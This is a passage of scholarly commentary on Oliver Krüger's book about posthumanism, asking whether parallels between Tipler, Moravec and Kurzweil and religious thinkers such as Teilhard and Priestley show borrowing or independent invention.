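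In *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (2022), Sarah Perez and Bastiaan van Rijn find Krüger's refusal of the label convincing but don't think the question matters much. The first edition used posthumanism to challenge the sociological view that religion and science are separate systems with separate functions, and they regret that Krüger cut much of this discussion to reach a wider audience. They see the book's main promise for their discipline in comparisons, for instance with the Raelians, a religious movement that also draws on science and technology.

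### Does likeness show transmission?

Perez and van Rijn list parallels with religion separately from elements that posthumanists share with religious traditions or may have taken from them. This matters because people can arrive at similar ideas independently. Krüger complains that earlier scholars never used historical sources to trace how religious theories turned into secular ones.

Krüger meets this standard for Tipler, who cites Teilhard and the natural theologians by name and presented his theory at a theological symposium in Chicago in 1988. There is weaker evidence for Hans Moravec, who took part in Tipler's Omega Point colloquium in 1990 and later borrowed the term, misspelling its inventor's name as "Tielhard".

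Krüger's main evidence of borrowing in Kurzweil's case is the resemblance itself. A resemblance is stronger evidence when it includes details that two people are unlikely to choose independently, such as the name "Omega." Kurzweil's cosmos has few such details. Anyone who assumes that our intelligence will grow without limit, and that there is no other intelligent life, can work out that our intelligence will fill the universe.

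Kurzweil could also have found the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), a book he certainly knew, in which Moravec imagined the universe becoming "an extended thinking entity". In 1929, the British scientist J. D. Bernal had similarly speculated that humanity might end as masses of atoms communicating by radiation and finally dissolve into light. Even Bernal, a communist, may not have reached the idea independently of Christianity, because he had been a devout Catholic as a boy.

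Krüger discusses Blumenberg but does not take up another of his explanations for such likenesses. Blumenberg argued that Christianity left behind questions, such as where history as a whole is going, and that modern thinkers felt obliged to answer them even when their own methods could not. If so, Kurzweil could be giving a new answer to an inherited question when he tries to derive a destiny for the universe from curves of computing power, and he need not have learned anything from Teilhard.

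Kurzweil's childhood does suggest a possible link to Priestley, who was one of the founders of Unitarianism in England. Kurzweil's parents, Jewish refugees from Vienna, brought him up in a Unitarian congregation in New York. But the congregation taught its children about many religions, and it probably didn't teach them Priestley's ideas about the millennium. An interview or a marked copy of Tipler's book would be better evidence of influence than another parallel.
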